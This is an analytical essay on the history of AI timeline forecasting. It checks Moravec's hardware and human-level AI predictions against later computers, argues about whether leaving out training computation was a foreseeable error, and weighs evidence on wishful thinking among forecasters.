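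His views did change, but the surviving texts make 2010 hard to defend for either year. In the sentence Christiano quoted, 2010 is the date for a supercomputer. Moravec wrote in 1998 that nobody would use such a machine to imitate one person "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He expected humanlike machines to make economic sense only once their computers cost about $1,000. Moravec's account of 2004 places the change in his views before *Mind Children*, which weakens the possible reply from Yudkowsky that this is the later Moravec. In 1974 he had imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, which might reach a trillion operations per second in about ten years for a few billion dollars. By the end of the decade he was hoping for an effort like that of the nuclear weapons laboratories, which would take about twenty years. By the mid-1980s he thought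 that even a supercomputer for AI was unlikely, and he began to calculate when cheap machines would be fast enough. His dates therefore moved partly because he changed his mind about how much money anyone would spend.

That account is a recollection, but a timetable Moravec published three years after the book supports it. In *The Universal Robot*, he expected robots with about the brainpower of a reptile between 2000 and 2010, robots that learn like small mammals by 2020, robots that rehearse their actions in simulation by 2030, and robots with most human abilities between 2030 and 2040. If he had forecast in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, he would have had to postpone it by at least twenty years within three years. The publisher's description of *Mind Children* also gives forty years for machines to match people in reasoning, perception and action, which fits 2028 much better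 than 2010.

| Year of text | Brain, operations per second | Arrival of the hardware | Arrival of human-level machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About 10^12 | 1986 for $1 million | No separate date |
| 1988 | 10^13 | Before 2010 for $10 million, by 2030 for $1,000 | About 2028, on one reading |
| 1991 | 10^13 | Within fifty years | 2030 to 2040 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | 2020s for about $1,000 | "Around 2020" in one reply, within fifty years for all human skills |

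The texts support Gwern's reading only in part. In 1998 Moravec wrote that AI research "must wait for the power to become more affordable". But he also thought that programs improved as their authors got faster computers, and his *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* describes the arrival of intelligent machines as "paced by the growth of computing power". In a reply to Hanson, he imagined 1,000 researchers, each with a computer that costs $100,000 a year and executes 10^8 instructions per second, while the price of computing halves every year. If AI requires 10^14 instructions per second, a millionfold increase, it arrives after about twenty doublings, in year 20. If the employer dismisses seven eighths of the researchers and gives their budget to the remaining 125, AI could arrive in year 17, provided that they can make the same discoveries in less time. In this model the research continues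 while the hardware improves and is finished when the hardware is fast enough.

Moravec presented the model as a simplification, but later in the discussion he described himself as "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020". That is the earliest of the dates he gave in the 1990s. Elon University's database of predictions records a 1995 *Wired* interview whose headline gives 2040 for robots as smart as people. He repeated that year around 1999 in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, though the line above his own copy of the article gives 2050 as the date by which robot brains will start to rival human intelligence.

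Moravec thus usually expected human-level machines between about 2020 and 2040, and thought they would arrive anywhere from zero to about twenty years after sufficient hardware. The absence of strong AI in 2010 does not refute these forecasts. Correcting the dates does not affect Yudkowsky's objection to the method, because Moravec based every one of them on the computation needed to run a brain when predicting when the hardware would be ready.

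### When the speed and the price arrived

The hardware forecasts are easier to check. The one from 1976 was badly wrong by Moravec's own later figures. He said in 1976 that a million machines, each capable of a million instructions per second, would cost a billion dollars, and he predicted that the price would fall to a million dollars by 1986. In 1998 he wrote that a low-end personal computer of that speed still cost about $1,000 in 1990, which puts the price of a million of them at a billion dollars. The comparison is rough, because his 1976 price was for bare processors and memory bought in bulk, but that difference cannot explain a factor of a thousand.

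The 1988 forecast was much more accurate. A note in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* says Moravec "just about nailed" the date for a supercomputer capable of ten trillion operations per second, and gives the actual year as 2008. But Japan's Earth Simulator had already reached about 36 trillion floating-point operations per second in 2002, and Moravec mentioned in 2004 that several supercomputers had passed ten trillion by the early 2000s. Yudkowsky may have had a different milestone in mind, since in 2008 IBM's Roadrunner became the first machine to sustain 10^15 operations per second, a hundred times the speed in Moravec's forecast.

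The Earth Simulator was fast enough, but it cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and Moravec had also forecast a price. Soon afterwards, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 dual-processor Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured slightly more than ten trillion operations per second. Moravec dated this to 2004, though the machine was already on the list of the world's fastest computers in November 2003. Either date meets his forecast of "before 2010" by several years.

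His two price targets also imply a date for the supercomputer. In 1991 he wrote that calculating machines had improved a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century. At that rate, the price of a given machine falls from $10 million to $1,000 in about 27 years. A machine that costs $1,000 in 2030 would have cost $10 million in 2003 and $10,000 in about 2023. This would explain why, in 2004, he remembered his forecast as ten trillion operations in a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030, although the book says $1,000.

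The $1,000 machine also arrived early. In November 2020 Sony and Microsoft released $500 game consoles with graphics processors rated at 10 and 12 trillion floating-point operations per second. These are peak ratings at modest precision on specialised chips, a more lenient standard than the Virginia Tech benchmark. Even so, the forecast was about right and, if anything, pessimistic.

Moravec expected the supercomputers of a decade later to be more than powerful enough for his higher 1998 target, and IBM's BlueGene/L passed 10^14 in 2005. But in the passage that the Foresight Institute quotes, he thought the personal computers of 2008 about matched a brain weighing a tenth of a gram, 15,000 times lighter than a human one. Closing that gap takes about fourteen doublings, or until 2029 at one every eighteen months.

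By early 2011 the fastest supercomputer was China's Tianhe-1A, at 2.57 × 10^15 operations per second. That was more than 250 times what Moravec had estimated in 1988 that a brain required, and more than 25 times his later figure. According to Slashdot's *New Hardware Needed For Future Computational Brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski said that such machines still had trouble with vision, movement and common sense. Moravec had predicted that the owners of supercomputers would use them for other things, so these weaknesses don't contradict his forecast.

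### The cost of finding the program

Moravec knew that someone would have to find the program, and he had thought since the 1970s about how much work the search would take. In his 1976 essay, he observed that the number of trials needed to find the best arrangement of a set of parts usually grows exponentially with the number of parts. Designers avoid most of these trials by perfecting small groups of parts separately and then combining them, which helps for the same reason that credit for a correct first half would have helped Friedberg's programs. The result is less efficient than the best possible design but takes less time to find, and Moravec thought that this tradeoff occurs in both nature and technology.

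He was also optimistic because octopuses, crows, dolphins and elephants had all become clever along separate evolutionary lines, which suggested that intelligence might not be very hard to construct. He thought human culture would help too, because people try out ideas, keep the best and combine them, as evolution does, but orders of magnitude faster. He also expected fast computers to help with the search, because researchers could run crude programs that were too slow for existing machines, learn from them, and use them to build better programs. He compared this to flight, where designers learned to refine wings only after a powerful engine had got a clumsy aeroplane into the air.

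By 1991 Moravec had a more definite plan, which was to add abilities to robots in roughly the order animals had acquired them. He thought that copying nervous systems directly was too slow and that conventional AI had dealt with only about a millionth of the problem. His learning robots would choose among alternative actions, each with a numerical weight, and internal "pain" and "pleasure" signals would lower or raise the weights of recent choices. He expected teaching them this way to be very tedious. A robot could save time by rehearsing in a simulated kitchen, but that would need another large increase in computing power. Many patient researchers would also have to supply knowledge that had taken millions of years to evolve in people.

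In his 1998 paper, Moravec separated the computing needed to train a program from the computing needed to run it. He noted that developers had trained the speech and text recognition programs of the day over months or years, while every customer's copy came already trained. Robots could work the same way, with a factory computer, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as one that fits in a robot, processing the training data and the manufacturer copying the results into every robot. If the robot's computer ran at 10^14 instructions per second, the factory's would run at 10^17, and a year of training would take about 3 × 10^24 instructions. Moravec did not do this multiplication or say why a thousand times should be enough. On his own price curve, the larger machine would not have delayed anything, because a thousand $1,000 computers cost only a million dollars.

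Moravec came closest to estimating the size of evolution's search in his discussion with Hanson. He assumed that a "feasible (but non-zero!)" amount of engineering trial and error could produce AI, because evolution had needed no more than about 10^18 "survival experiments", including all the failures. He gave no derivation. If every experiment had involved as much computation as a human childhood, which is 10^22 operations at his 1988 rate, the total would be 10^40, within a factor of ten of Cotra's estimate of the computation evolution used. Most animals have had far smaller brains and shorter lives, so this total greatly overstates the computation implied by his figure. Moravec thought 10^18 was small enough to be encouraging, and that engineers had already repeated much of the work. In his view, information technology was retracing the evolution of nervous systems at about ten million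 times the original speed.

Hanson asked why computing power should be the limit. Many AI researchers had deliberately chosen problems where they thought progress depended on how much knowledge their programs had, and faster computers might do little for those. Moravec answered that most human skill is unconscious and requires both enormous computing power and enormous stores of knowledge. When Hanson pressed him, he conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received vast computers, but he maintained that under current conditions computing power limited the rate of progress. Wlodzislaw Duch, who worked on computational intelligence, objected that speed was necessary but that a machine also needed the right structure. Moravec replied that nature had shown there was a path of small, individually useful steps, and that engineers could "cheat" by looking at the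 biological answers.

None of these replies gave a cost for the search. Hanson pointed this out in March 1998, after reading the model with the 1,000 researchers. He wrote that to complete the model, Moravec would have to say how many trial-and-error steps were needed, how much each cost, and how the number of trials depended on the number of researchers.

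## Whether leaving out training was a visible mistake, 1988 to 2007

Hanson wanted to know how many trials it would take to find the right program. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, "OpenPhil" accuses Moravec of leaving out something else, the computation needed to train a learning program once someone has designed it. People had been writing programs that learn since the 1950s, and several published their training times.

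### Programs that people wrote and then ran

Yudkowsky argues that most AI programs in 1988 had no long training phase. To make a chess program, a programmer wrote a procedure for searching through moves and ran it. The programmer might also add a library of openings, or play many trial games to adjust how much the program valued a knight or a bishop. He says people came to see a long training phase as always necessary only after deep learning took over in the late 2000s, when developers began to use thousands, millions or billions of times as much computation for training as for running the result. He adds that in Moravec's day nobody could train a neural network more than about three layers deep, so Moravec "had no way of knowing" that the field would turn to enormous training runs.

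Deep Blue still fit this description in 1997. IBM's engineers tuned how it scored positions beforehand, but its strength came from searching during games.

Yudkowsky also writes that in 1999 he expected that artificial minds would have to learn a great deal, but would do it while thinking, not in a separate phase of gradient descent. Even so, a machine that learns from its own activity for 20 years carries out 20 years' worth of operations before it is competent, and this computation appears in the forecast as a delay.

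### Learning programs before 1990

Arthur Samuel of IBM published the best-known early example in 1959. His checkers program judged a position by adding up weighted features, and it adjusted the weights by playing against a copy of itself. Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, notes that Samuel designed several of the features with help from human experts. Samuel also had to give the program an intermediate goal, material advantage, because winning alone was too distant a target. He reported that in eight or ten hours of machine time the program could learn to play better than he did.

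Anyone who knew Samuel's work knew that a program might have to learn before it was any good, and that his had learned in less than a day on the same computer that played the game. A forecaster counting in decades could reasonably ignore a day, so Samuel's program is more a reason to excuse Moravec for leaving out training than to fault him for it.

Backpropagation, which became famous in 1986, gave a different impression. Plaut and Hinton (1987) wrote that difficult tasks that had been "too ambitious" for earlier training methods were plausible with backpropagation, and they tried it on speech recognition. Researchers also began to measure how training time grew. In *Scaling Relationships in Back-Propagation Learning*, Tesauro trained networks to report whether an odd number of 32 inputs were on. The learning time grew as a power of the number of training examples when there were few of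 them, but increased without limit as the number approached a critical value.

The most alarming estimate came from Hinton's survey *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, which circulated as a technical report in 1987 and appeared in a journal in 1989. He argued that on an ordinary serial computer, training time grows roughly as the cube of the number of weights, the adjustable strengths of a network's connections. Doubling the weights doubles the time needed to process each example, and roughly doubles both the number of examples the network needs to generalise well and the number of passes through them. Training therefore takes about eight times as long.

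By the end of the 1980s some researchers needed supercomputers. Witbrock and Zagha, who worked at Carnegie Mellon, as Moravec did, began *An Implementation of Back-Propagation Learning on GF11, a Large SIMD Parallel Computer* (1989) by observing that simulations of neural networks "require huge computational resources". Their machine had 566 processors and a peak speed of 11 billion operations per second, about a thousandth of Moravec's estimate for the brain.

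Zhang, Mckenna and colleagues found that another parallel computer, the Connection Machine, could process 180 million connections a second when it ran a network and 40 million when it trained one. A single training step therefore took about four and a half times as long as a single use. Training takes a lot of computation because a network needs so many of these steps. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network with three hidden layers to read handwritten digits from envelopes. They showed it 7,291 examples 23 times over, or about 168,000 steps, which took three days on a workstation. If each step took four and a half times as much computation as reading a digit, the training took as much computation as reading about 750,000 digits.

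Most of this came too late for Moravec to use in *Mind Children*. Before the book appeared, he could have read Samuel, the first papers on backpropagation and perhaps Hinton's report. These described one of several approaches to AI, and nothing in them suggested that it would displace the others.

### Ten million moves of backgammon

TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s, is the strongest evidence that training could take far more computation than use. It was a neural network that estimated each side's chance of winning from a given backgammon position. The network started with random weights and played both sides. After each move, the program adjusted the weights to bring its previous estimate closer to its new one, and at the end of the game it adjusted them to bring its last estimate closer to the actual result. The best of the early versions had 198 inputs,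 40 hidden units and four outputs, for a total of about 8,000 weights.

Tesauro reported that that version trained for 200,000 games, which took two weeks on an IBM workstation. It then won 66.2 percent of its games against a commercial program. A network of the same kind trained on a large collection of expert moves won 59.4 percent.

A normal game lasts 50 to 60 moves, counting both sides, so the number of training moves was about

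200,000 games × 55 moves = 11,000,000 moves.

The program chose each of them as it would in a real game, by scoring every legal move. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) puts the average number of legal moves at about 20. After choosing a move, the program adjusted its weights, which took less computation than scoring the 20 candidates. Training therefore used between 11 million and 22 million times as much computation as choosing one move. The true figure is a little higher, because games between random players can last hundreds or thousands of moves.

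Tesauro contrasted his program with other strong game programs, which searched deeply during play, while his used "massive computing power for extensive off-line training". His article appeared in March 1995 in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine that computer scientists of all kinds read. By then a later version had finished within one point of a former world champion, Bill Robertie, over 40 games. So the idea of using millions of times as much computation to train a program as to run it once had been published and shown to work a decade before the deep learning revolution.

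A ratio of ten million does little damage to Moravec's forecast, because the machine that runs a program can also train it if given enough time. A brain does 630 million times as much computation in 20 years of growing up as in one second of thought. TD-Gammon likewise trained in two weeks on a workstation that could choose a move in about a tenth of a second. The total computation was also small. Scoring 20 candidate moves with 8,000 weights takes about 320,000 operations, so 11 million moves take about 3.5 × 10^12, and adjusting the weights at most doubles that. At the speed Moravec gave in 1988, a brain performs that many operations in less than a second.

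TD-Gammon looks much less efficient if one counts games. Someone who played ten games a day would need 55 years to play 200,000, and people reach a similar standard far sooner. Tesauro's explanation was that the result of a game provides one or two bits of information, whereas several thousand weights, each accurate to between four and eight bits, hold tens of thousands. If he is right, a larger network needs more games as well as more computation per game. His measurements were consistent with this, since computing time grew with the square of the number of weights. The largest network in this comparison had 40 hidden units, so the evidence covered only a small range.

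### The Netflix Prize

Yudkowsky's best evidence that few people could have foreseen modern training is a contest that Netflix opened in October 2006, almost twenty years after *Mind Children*. Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings with 10 percent less error than its own system. Entrants trained their programs on more than 100 million ratings by 480,189 users, according to Paterek (2007), who was one of them, and Netflix scored the programs on other ratings that it kept back. Yudkowsky says this was the first time that the kind of contest machine-learning researchers now take for granted received wide public attention.

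A team called BellKor won the first annual prize in 2007 with an error about 8.4 percent below Netflix's. Its entry blended 107 sets of predictions from several families of methods. Some methods matched customers with similar tastes or films with similar audiences, and others described each customer and film by a short list of numbers. A few used small two-layer neural networks called restricted Boltzmann machines. Yudkowsky writes that a modern reader would ask why a team that could train 107 models didn't train one larger model. He answers that nobody had a standard way to put far more computation into a single model and get better results. He says wider networks helped little and deeper ones "simply didn't work".

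Returns diminished quickly as the team combined more results. According to its paper, which *bellkor algorithm overview* (2008) quotes, a blend of three results had an error of 0.8793, an improvement of about 7.6 percent. Eleven results gave 8 percent, and the other 96 of the 107 added less than half a percentage point. Averaging helps when models make different mistakes, and after the first few, most of the team's models were making similar ones. The winners advised others to look for substantially different approaches instead of refining a single technique. They also thought far fewer than 107 results were necessary, so that number overstates how much computation the best method of the day could use.

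*bellkor ensemble for recommendations* (2007) expressed feeling "a little queasy" about the approach, because such a blend is hard to explain and likely to fit chance patterns in the data. A single very large model would also have been likely to fit chance patterns, since the supply of ratings was fixed and a model with enough parameters can memorise them. Tesauro had met this problem in backgammon endgames, where networks that learned from a fixed set of expert moves stopped improving once they had enough hidden units. Networks that learned from their own play kept improving at every size he tried, because each game supplied new positions.

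One reliable way to turn computation into better performance existed in 1992, but it worked only where a computer could generate unlimited experience. Backgammon suited this method unusually well, even among games. Tesauro thought the dice helped by forcing the program to explore and by making the chance of winning change smoothly from one position to the next. He expected chess and Go to be harder. He also warned that a program for financial markets might have only a fixed amount of history to learn from, a limit the Netflix entrants later faced.

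Yudkowsky goes too far when he says that the statistical methods of the time "didn't involve enormous massive training phases in the modern sense". Their training was small in absolute terms, but not relative to the computation needed to use them. In December 2006 Simon Funk, then one of the leading entrants in the Netflix contest, published a method that described each customer and film by a few dozen numbers and fitted them by gradient descent, one rating at a time. A single pass through the data took more than 100 million times as much computation as predicting one rating, and Funk made many passes on an ordinary computer. The Netflix entrants understood training well, but they lacked a single model that kept getting better as it grew.

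### Twenty years at brain speed

How much the omission matters depends on how much experience a machine needs. Suppose that it runs at Moravec's 1988 figure of 10^13 operations per second and learns as efficiently as a child. Twenty years last 6.3 × 10^8 seconds, so growing up takes

10^13 operations per second × 6.3 × 10^8 seconds = 6.3 × 10^21 operations.

A machine fast enough to run the mind could also train it in 20 years, but its owners would finish sooner if they waited for a faster machine. On Moravec's price curve, the speed available for the same money rises a thousandfold every 20 years, which means it doubles about every two years. If the owners wait five and a half years, they can buy a machine seven times as fast and train the mind in three years, so it is ready eight and a half years after the first brain-speed computer. The last column of the table gives the shortest such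 delay for learners that need more experience than a child.

| Experience needed, compared with a child | Total operations | Speed needed to finish in 20 years | Shortest delay on a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 6 × 10^21 | 10^13 per second | 8.5 years |
| 1,000 times as much | 6 × 10^24 | 10^16 per second | 28 years |
| 1,000,000 times as much | 6 × 10^27 | 10^19 per second | 48 years |

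Leaving out training implicitly assumes that the machine will learn efficiently. If it needs only about as much experience as a child, the resulting error in the forecast date is smaller than the uncertainty in any of Moravec's dates, but if it needs a million times as much, the error is about half a century.

The effect of leaving out training also depends on which forecast is being criticised. The imaginary Moravec expects AI as soon as a supercomputer is fast enough, so any need for training makes his forecast too early. Moravec himself tied humanlike machines to the $1,000 computer that he expected by 2030. On his figures, $10 million would buy 10,000 of these computers in 2030. Together they could perform 3 × 10^24 operations in a year, enough for 500 childhoods, and the owners could then copy the result to any number of other machines. His forecast therefore allows for a learner 500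 times less efficient than a child. A learner that needed a million times a child's experience would exceed this allowance by a factor of 2,000 and, on the same budget, would arrive some 22 years later, in the early 2050s.

Forecasters had two kinds of evidence about how efficiently a future machine could learn. Children showed that 10^22 operations could be enough, but the neural networks of the time suggested that far more would be needed. If the brain has 10^14 connections and each counts as one weight, Hinton's cube rule gives about 10^42 operations, which falls between Cotra's estimate of evolution's entire computation and the one that Yudkowsky remembers. Extending Tesauro's square rule from 8,000 weights to 10^14 gives about 10^33. Neither rule can hold for brains, since children learn with that many connections in two decades. But a forecaster who expected AI to consist of very large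 neural networks of the existing kind could have calculated before 1995 that training would take an enormous amount of computation.

People still disagree about which kind of evidence to use. Cotra based her thousandfold allowance for inefficient learning partly on the models of 2020. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* Steven Byrnes objects that those models are evidence about deep neural networks, not about whatever algorithm the brain uses. If researchers discovered that algorithm, he argues, a machine running it should learn from about as much experience as a person. He expects it to need less computation than a simulated brain, because a programmer can replace a circuit of 30 neurons that produces a regular rhythm with one line of code. His argument is conditional, and he says he doesn't exactly believe its assumptions. Moravec's forecast needed something similar to be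 true, and in 1988 nobody could test it on a learning program anywhere near the scale of a brain.

The child's efficiency also comes partly from a nervous system that evolution had already shaped. Engineers who don't know its design would have to find it first, which brings us back to Hanson's question.

### 1988 and 1999

In 1988 it was possible to know that leaving out training would bias the forecast low. A mind that has to learn needs more computation than it uses in any one second, and Turing had said in 1950 that a machine would need an education. But other errors could have biased the forecast high, so this doesn't mean the forecast as a whole was foreseeably too low. For example, if engineers could run a mind on a thousandth of the computation a brain uses, that would cancel a thousandfold disadvantage in learning. The published evidence from before 1988 doesn't show which effect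 would be larger.

The evidence was stronger by the late 1990s, so leaving out training should count more against the forecasts of 1998 and 1999. TD-Gammon had become famous, and banks were using LeCun's later networks to read cheques. But Moravec had noticed the omission by then, and he did not ignore it, since his 1998 paper includes a factory computer for training robots.

Yudkowsky's expectation in 1999 is harder to defend on these grounds. He knew that an artificial mind would have to learn, and Tesauro had described a long and successful training phase in a widely read magazine four years earlier. Yet a forecaster who relied entirely on training ever larger networks would have looked mistaken for another decade. The examples supporting that approach had only thousands of weights and did narrow tasks, and in 2007 the winners of the richest prize in machine learning were still advising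 people to combine different methods.

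## Whether early forecasters believed what they wished

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the character "OpenPhil" suggests that Moravec in 1988 and Yudkowsky himself at nineteen overlooked the computation needed for training because they wanted AI to arrive early. "OpenPhil" calls this gap "so very obvious", but admits that the suggestion "may be a bit uncharitable".

The charge of wishful thinking has two parts. The first is that a competent person at the time should have seen that training takes a lot of computation. Old papers and programs can settle this, and those from before 1988 support it only weakly. The second is that a wish for early AI kept the two forecasters from seeing it. To support this, a critic has to show that they had the wish and that someone with the same information but no such wish would have done better. "OpenPhil" offers no such evidence and infers the wish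 from the obviousness of the gap.

Leaving out training can be weak evidence that a forecaster longed for AI, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that 95 of every 100 forecasters who long for AI would leave it out. If the gap is so obvious that only 10 of every 100 indifferent forecasters would miss it, then missing it multiplies the odds that a forecaster longed for AI by 9.5. If 90 of every 100 indifferent forecasters would miss it too, those odds rise by only about 6 percent. The claim that forecasters missed the gap because they longed for AI therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that the gap was obvious.

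In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that wishes can affect beliefs, but that people can't simply believe whatever they like. They try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and the wish influences which memories and arguments they look for and how closely they check them. In one of her experiments, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was a serious health risk for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little, while men's coffee drinking made no such difference. The men read the same article but had no personal reason to want it to be false. Without a comparison like this, doubts among the coffee drinkers could just mean that the article was poor.

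### What the two men wanted

Yudkowsky has written about his own wish for superintelligence to arrive soon. He recalls that as a teenager he used to say "People are dying for lack of superintelligence; let's aim for 2005". At a science fiction convention he had a T-shirt spray-painted with "Singularity 2005", the singularity being the point at which greater-than-human intelligence changes the world beyond prediction. His account comes from a partly comic dialogue written more than twenty years later, but it doesn't flatter him, so there is little reason to doubt it.

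But 2005 was his target, and his forecast was later. In 1999 he wrote that "the most realistic estimate for a seed AI transcendence is 2020", where a seed AI is one that can improve its own design. In the same sentence he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. Wishful thinking alone would not have put the event he wanted fifteen years after his target date, with a catastrophe before it, although the prospect of such a war would also have given him a reason to hurry.

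Yudkowsky may have neglected training for a more ordinary reason. He read *Mind Children* when he was twelve and started writing about computing trends and AI at sixteen, so he may have picked up the book's omissions along with its method. If so, his mistake and Moravec's are not independent cases of the same weakness. Yudkowsky partly defends his younger self. He says that for all anyone knew in 1999, six years of hard work might have been enough, because Moravec's estimate of the brain was almost irrelevant and the correct answer was "I don't know". That excuses the ambition to finish by 2005, but it doesn't support 2020 as the most realistic date.

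By 2021 he no longer wanted superhuman AI to come sooner, because he expected it to destroy the world. Yet he acknowledged that his behaviour implied a median date well before 2050, and Alexander's 2022 review on Astral Codex Ten mentions that he had offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. If his wishes had determined his forecasts, the change should have made them later. This evidence is only suggestive, because he had also seen the progress of deep learning by then, and someone who has spent his career warning of a danger has a motive to think it is close.

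Moravec had a personal reason to want intelligent machines. In *Mind Children* he imagined a robot surgeon that replaces a patient's brain with a simulation, one layer at a time, until the mind runs entirely on a computer, and he discussed such transfers as a way to escape death. He may have hoped to survive this way, but the book also presents intelligent machines as humanity's children, who will inherit the future while their biological parents fade away, and he welcomed that outcome too.

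Moravec's revisions are better evidence than his hopes about whether he believed what he wished, because many of them were unwelcome. Between 1976 and 1988 he postponed his predicted date for affordable hardware by more than twenty years. When he later raised his estimate of the brain's computing power, his own price curve implied a further delay of nearly seven years. He also had little to gain by ignoring training, since the factory computer he proposed for it in 1998 would not have delayed his forecast. A suspicious reader could reply that he chose the computer's size for that reason.

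### Hindsight and the obvious gap

The first claim, that the gap was obvious, is also open to a psychological objection. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff published experiments in which students read a short passage about an unfamiliar historical event. One passage described the fighting between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Some students read no ending, while others read one of four endings, presented as true. All then estimated how likely each of the four endings had been, given the facts in the passage. The table shows their average estimates.

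| Ending | Students given no ending | Students told that this ending was true |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

For every ending, the students who thought it had happened rated it as more likely than other students did, by 15 to 23 percentage points. Only one ending could be true, so for most of these students the effect came from false information. Students who had read different endings also disagreed about which facts in the passage mattered.

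In further experiments, Fischhoff asked students to ignore the ending and answer as they would have without knowing it, or as other students had answered without knowing it. Their estimates were still too high. The dispute over forecasts requires the same two kinds of judgment. "OpenPhil" has to judge what Moravec could have known in 1988, and Yudkowsky has to judge what he himself could see in 2006, when he dismissed the evolutionary figure.

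The finding about relevant facts also applies here. In 1997, Deep Blue, which needed very little training, was at least as reasonable a model for future AI as TD-Gammon, the backgammon program that needed millions of practice moves. TD-Gammon now looks like the sign that forecasters of the 1990s missed, but anyone who searches old journals for large training runs already knows that this approach succeeded.

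Hindsight bias can also make the second claim seem more plausible. Once an error seems obvious rather than unavoidable, people start asking what was wrong with the person who made it, and a known enthusiasm for AI is the easiest answer.

Fischhoff's results do not show that the gap was invisible, however. A shift of 15 to 23 points can make a possible outcome look probable, but it doesn't make an outcome nobody could have suspected look "so very obvious". His students had also learned only one fact about an obscure war. Yudkowsky's reply to "OpenPhil" describes a much stronger influence, a whole career in which deep learning was the only kind of AI that worked. Fischhoff did not measure the effect of anything like that.

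### Predictions and lifespans

Researchers have also looked for wishful thinking across many forecasters at once. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, proposed the Maes-Garreau law, which he named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. According to the law, people tend to predict that a wonderful technology will arrive at the latest date they could still expect to be alive. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces the idea to an informal survey by Maes. She collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers, and found that the dates matched the years in which the predictors would turn seventy. But the story comes from Kelly, who heard it from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and nobody kept the data.

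In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the law on predictions of human-level AI. They used 257 predictions made since 1950, which two researchers had collected for the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint when the predictor gave a range. He and Sotala could estimate how long the predictor would live for 55 of the 95. Only 12 of those 55 dates, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

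That is close to the number expected by chance. If 55 dates were scattered evenly over the thirty years before and after each predictor's expected death, about 10 would fall within an eleven-year window around it. The sample is too small to exclude a weak tendency to choose dates near one's expected death, but it rules out anything like the perfect match that Maes reported.

The test covers only dates near the end of a predictor's life, but someone who hopes to live to see AI should be happy with any earlier date too. A better check is whether older predictors give shorter waits. They should if they believe what they wish, because a thirty-year-old might live to see AI that is fifty years away, but a sixty-year-old probably won't. When AI Impacts examined an edited version of the same collection, the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, which has the expected sign but accounts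 for only about 0.03 percent of the variation. AI Impacts adds that the law might still hold for predictions about copying minds, which would directly save the predictor's life in a way that human-level AI would not.

The law is little help in judging whether Moravec and Yudkowsky believed what they wished. Moravec was born in 1948, so 2028, the date some readers find in *Mind Children*, fits the law if he expected to live to eighty but is ten years too late if he expected to live to seventy. A forty-year-old would also give roughly that date for anything he thought was forty years away. Yudkowsky expected AI when he would be about forty. He said he wanted to save people who were dying every day, which is a reason to want AI as early as possible at any age, and neither test could detect the influence of that wish.

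### Twenty years, thirty years

Armstrong and Sotala found more support for a different pattern. In their data, 34 of the 95 predictions (36 percent) put AI 16 to 25 years away. One explanation they discuss is that such a date makes a predictor's work seem important but won't prove him wrong during his career. If so, predictors are protecting their reputations rather than expressing a longing for AI. Predictors who weren't trying to be precise would also produce such a cluster, since people say "about twenty years" when they think something is neither close nor remote.

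They also reported that experts and non-experts gave similar dates, and that 15 failed predictions looked much like the rest. Neither comparison is informative. A prediction can only have failed by 2012 if its date had already passed, which excludes most long forecasts automatically. And Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, discovered that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. It recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", and they had taken it to mean that the predictor was an expert. Moravec appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong reanalysed the data by type of predictor:

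| Predictors | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on human-level general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The people working directly on human-level AI were the most optimistic. Wishful thinking could explain this, but so could career choice, since people who judge the evidence impartially and conclude that the goal is a century away are unlikely to devote a career to it. Armstrong also warned that the data were extremely sparse. Published predictions probably overrepresent people who expect AI soon, because they have more reason to announce it. A survey by Donald Michie in the early 1970s suggests that most computer scientists then did not expect human-level AI by 2014, but Armstrong and Sotala seem to have counted the entire survey as one prediction.

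Yudkowsky relies on a rule he attributes to the writer Charles Platt, that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years after the date of the forecast. His source is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), a NASA symposium talk by the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and added that, as Platt had pointed out, AI enthusiasts had been "making claims like this for the last thirty years". Platt's thirty years are therefore how long people had been making such claims. His remark suggests that the predicted date keeps receding, but not that every forecast puts AI exactly thirty years away. A later reprint of Vinge's talk gives the source as a private communication, so there may be no published version of Platt's remark to check.

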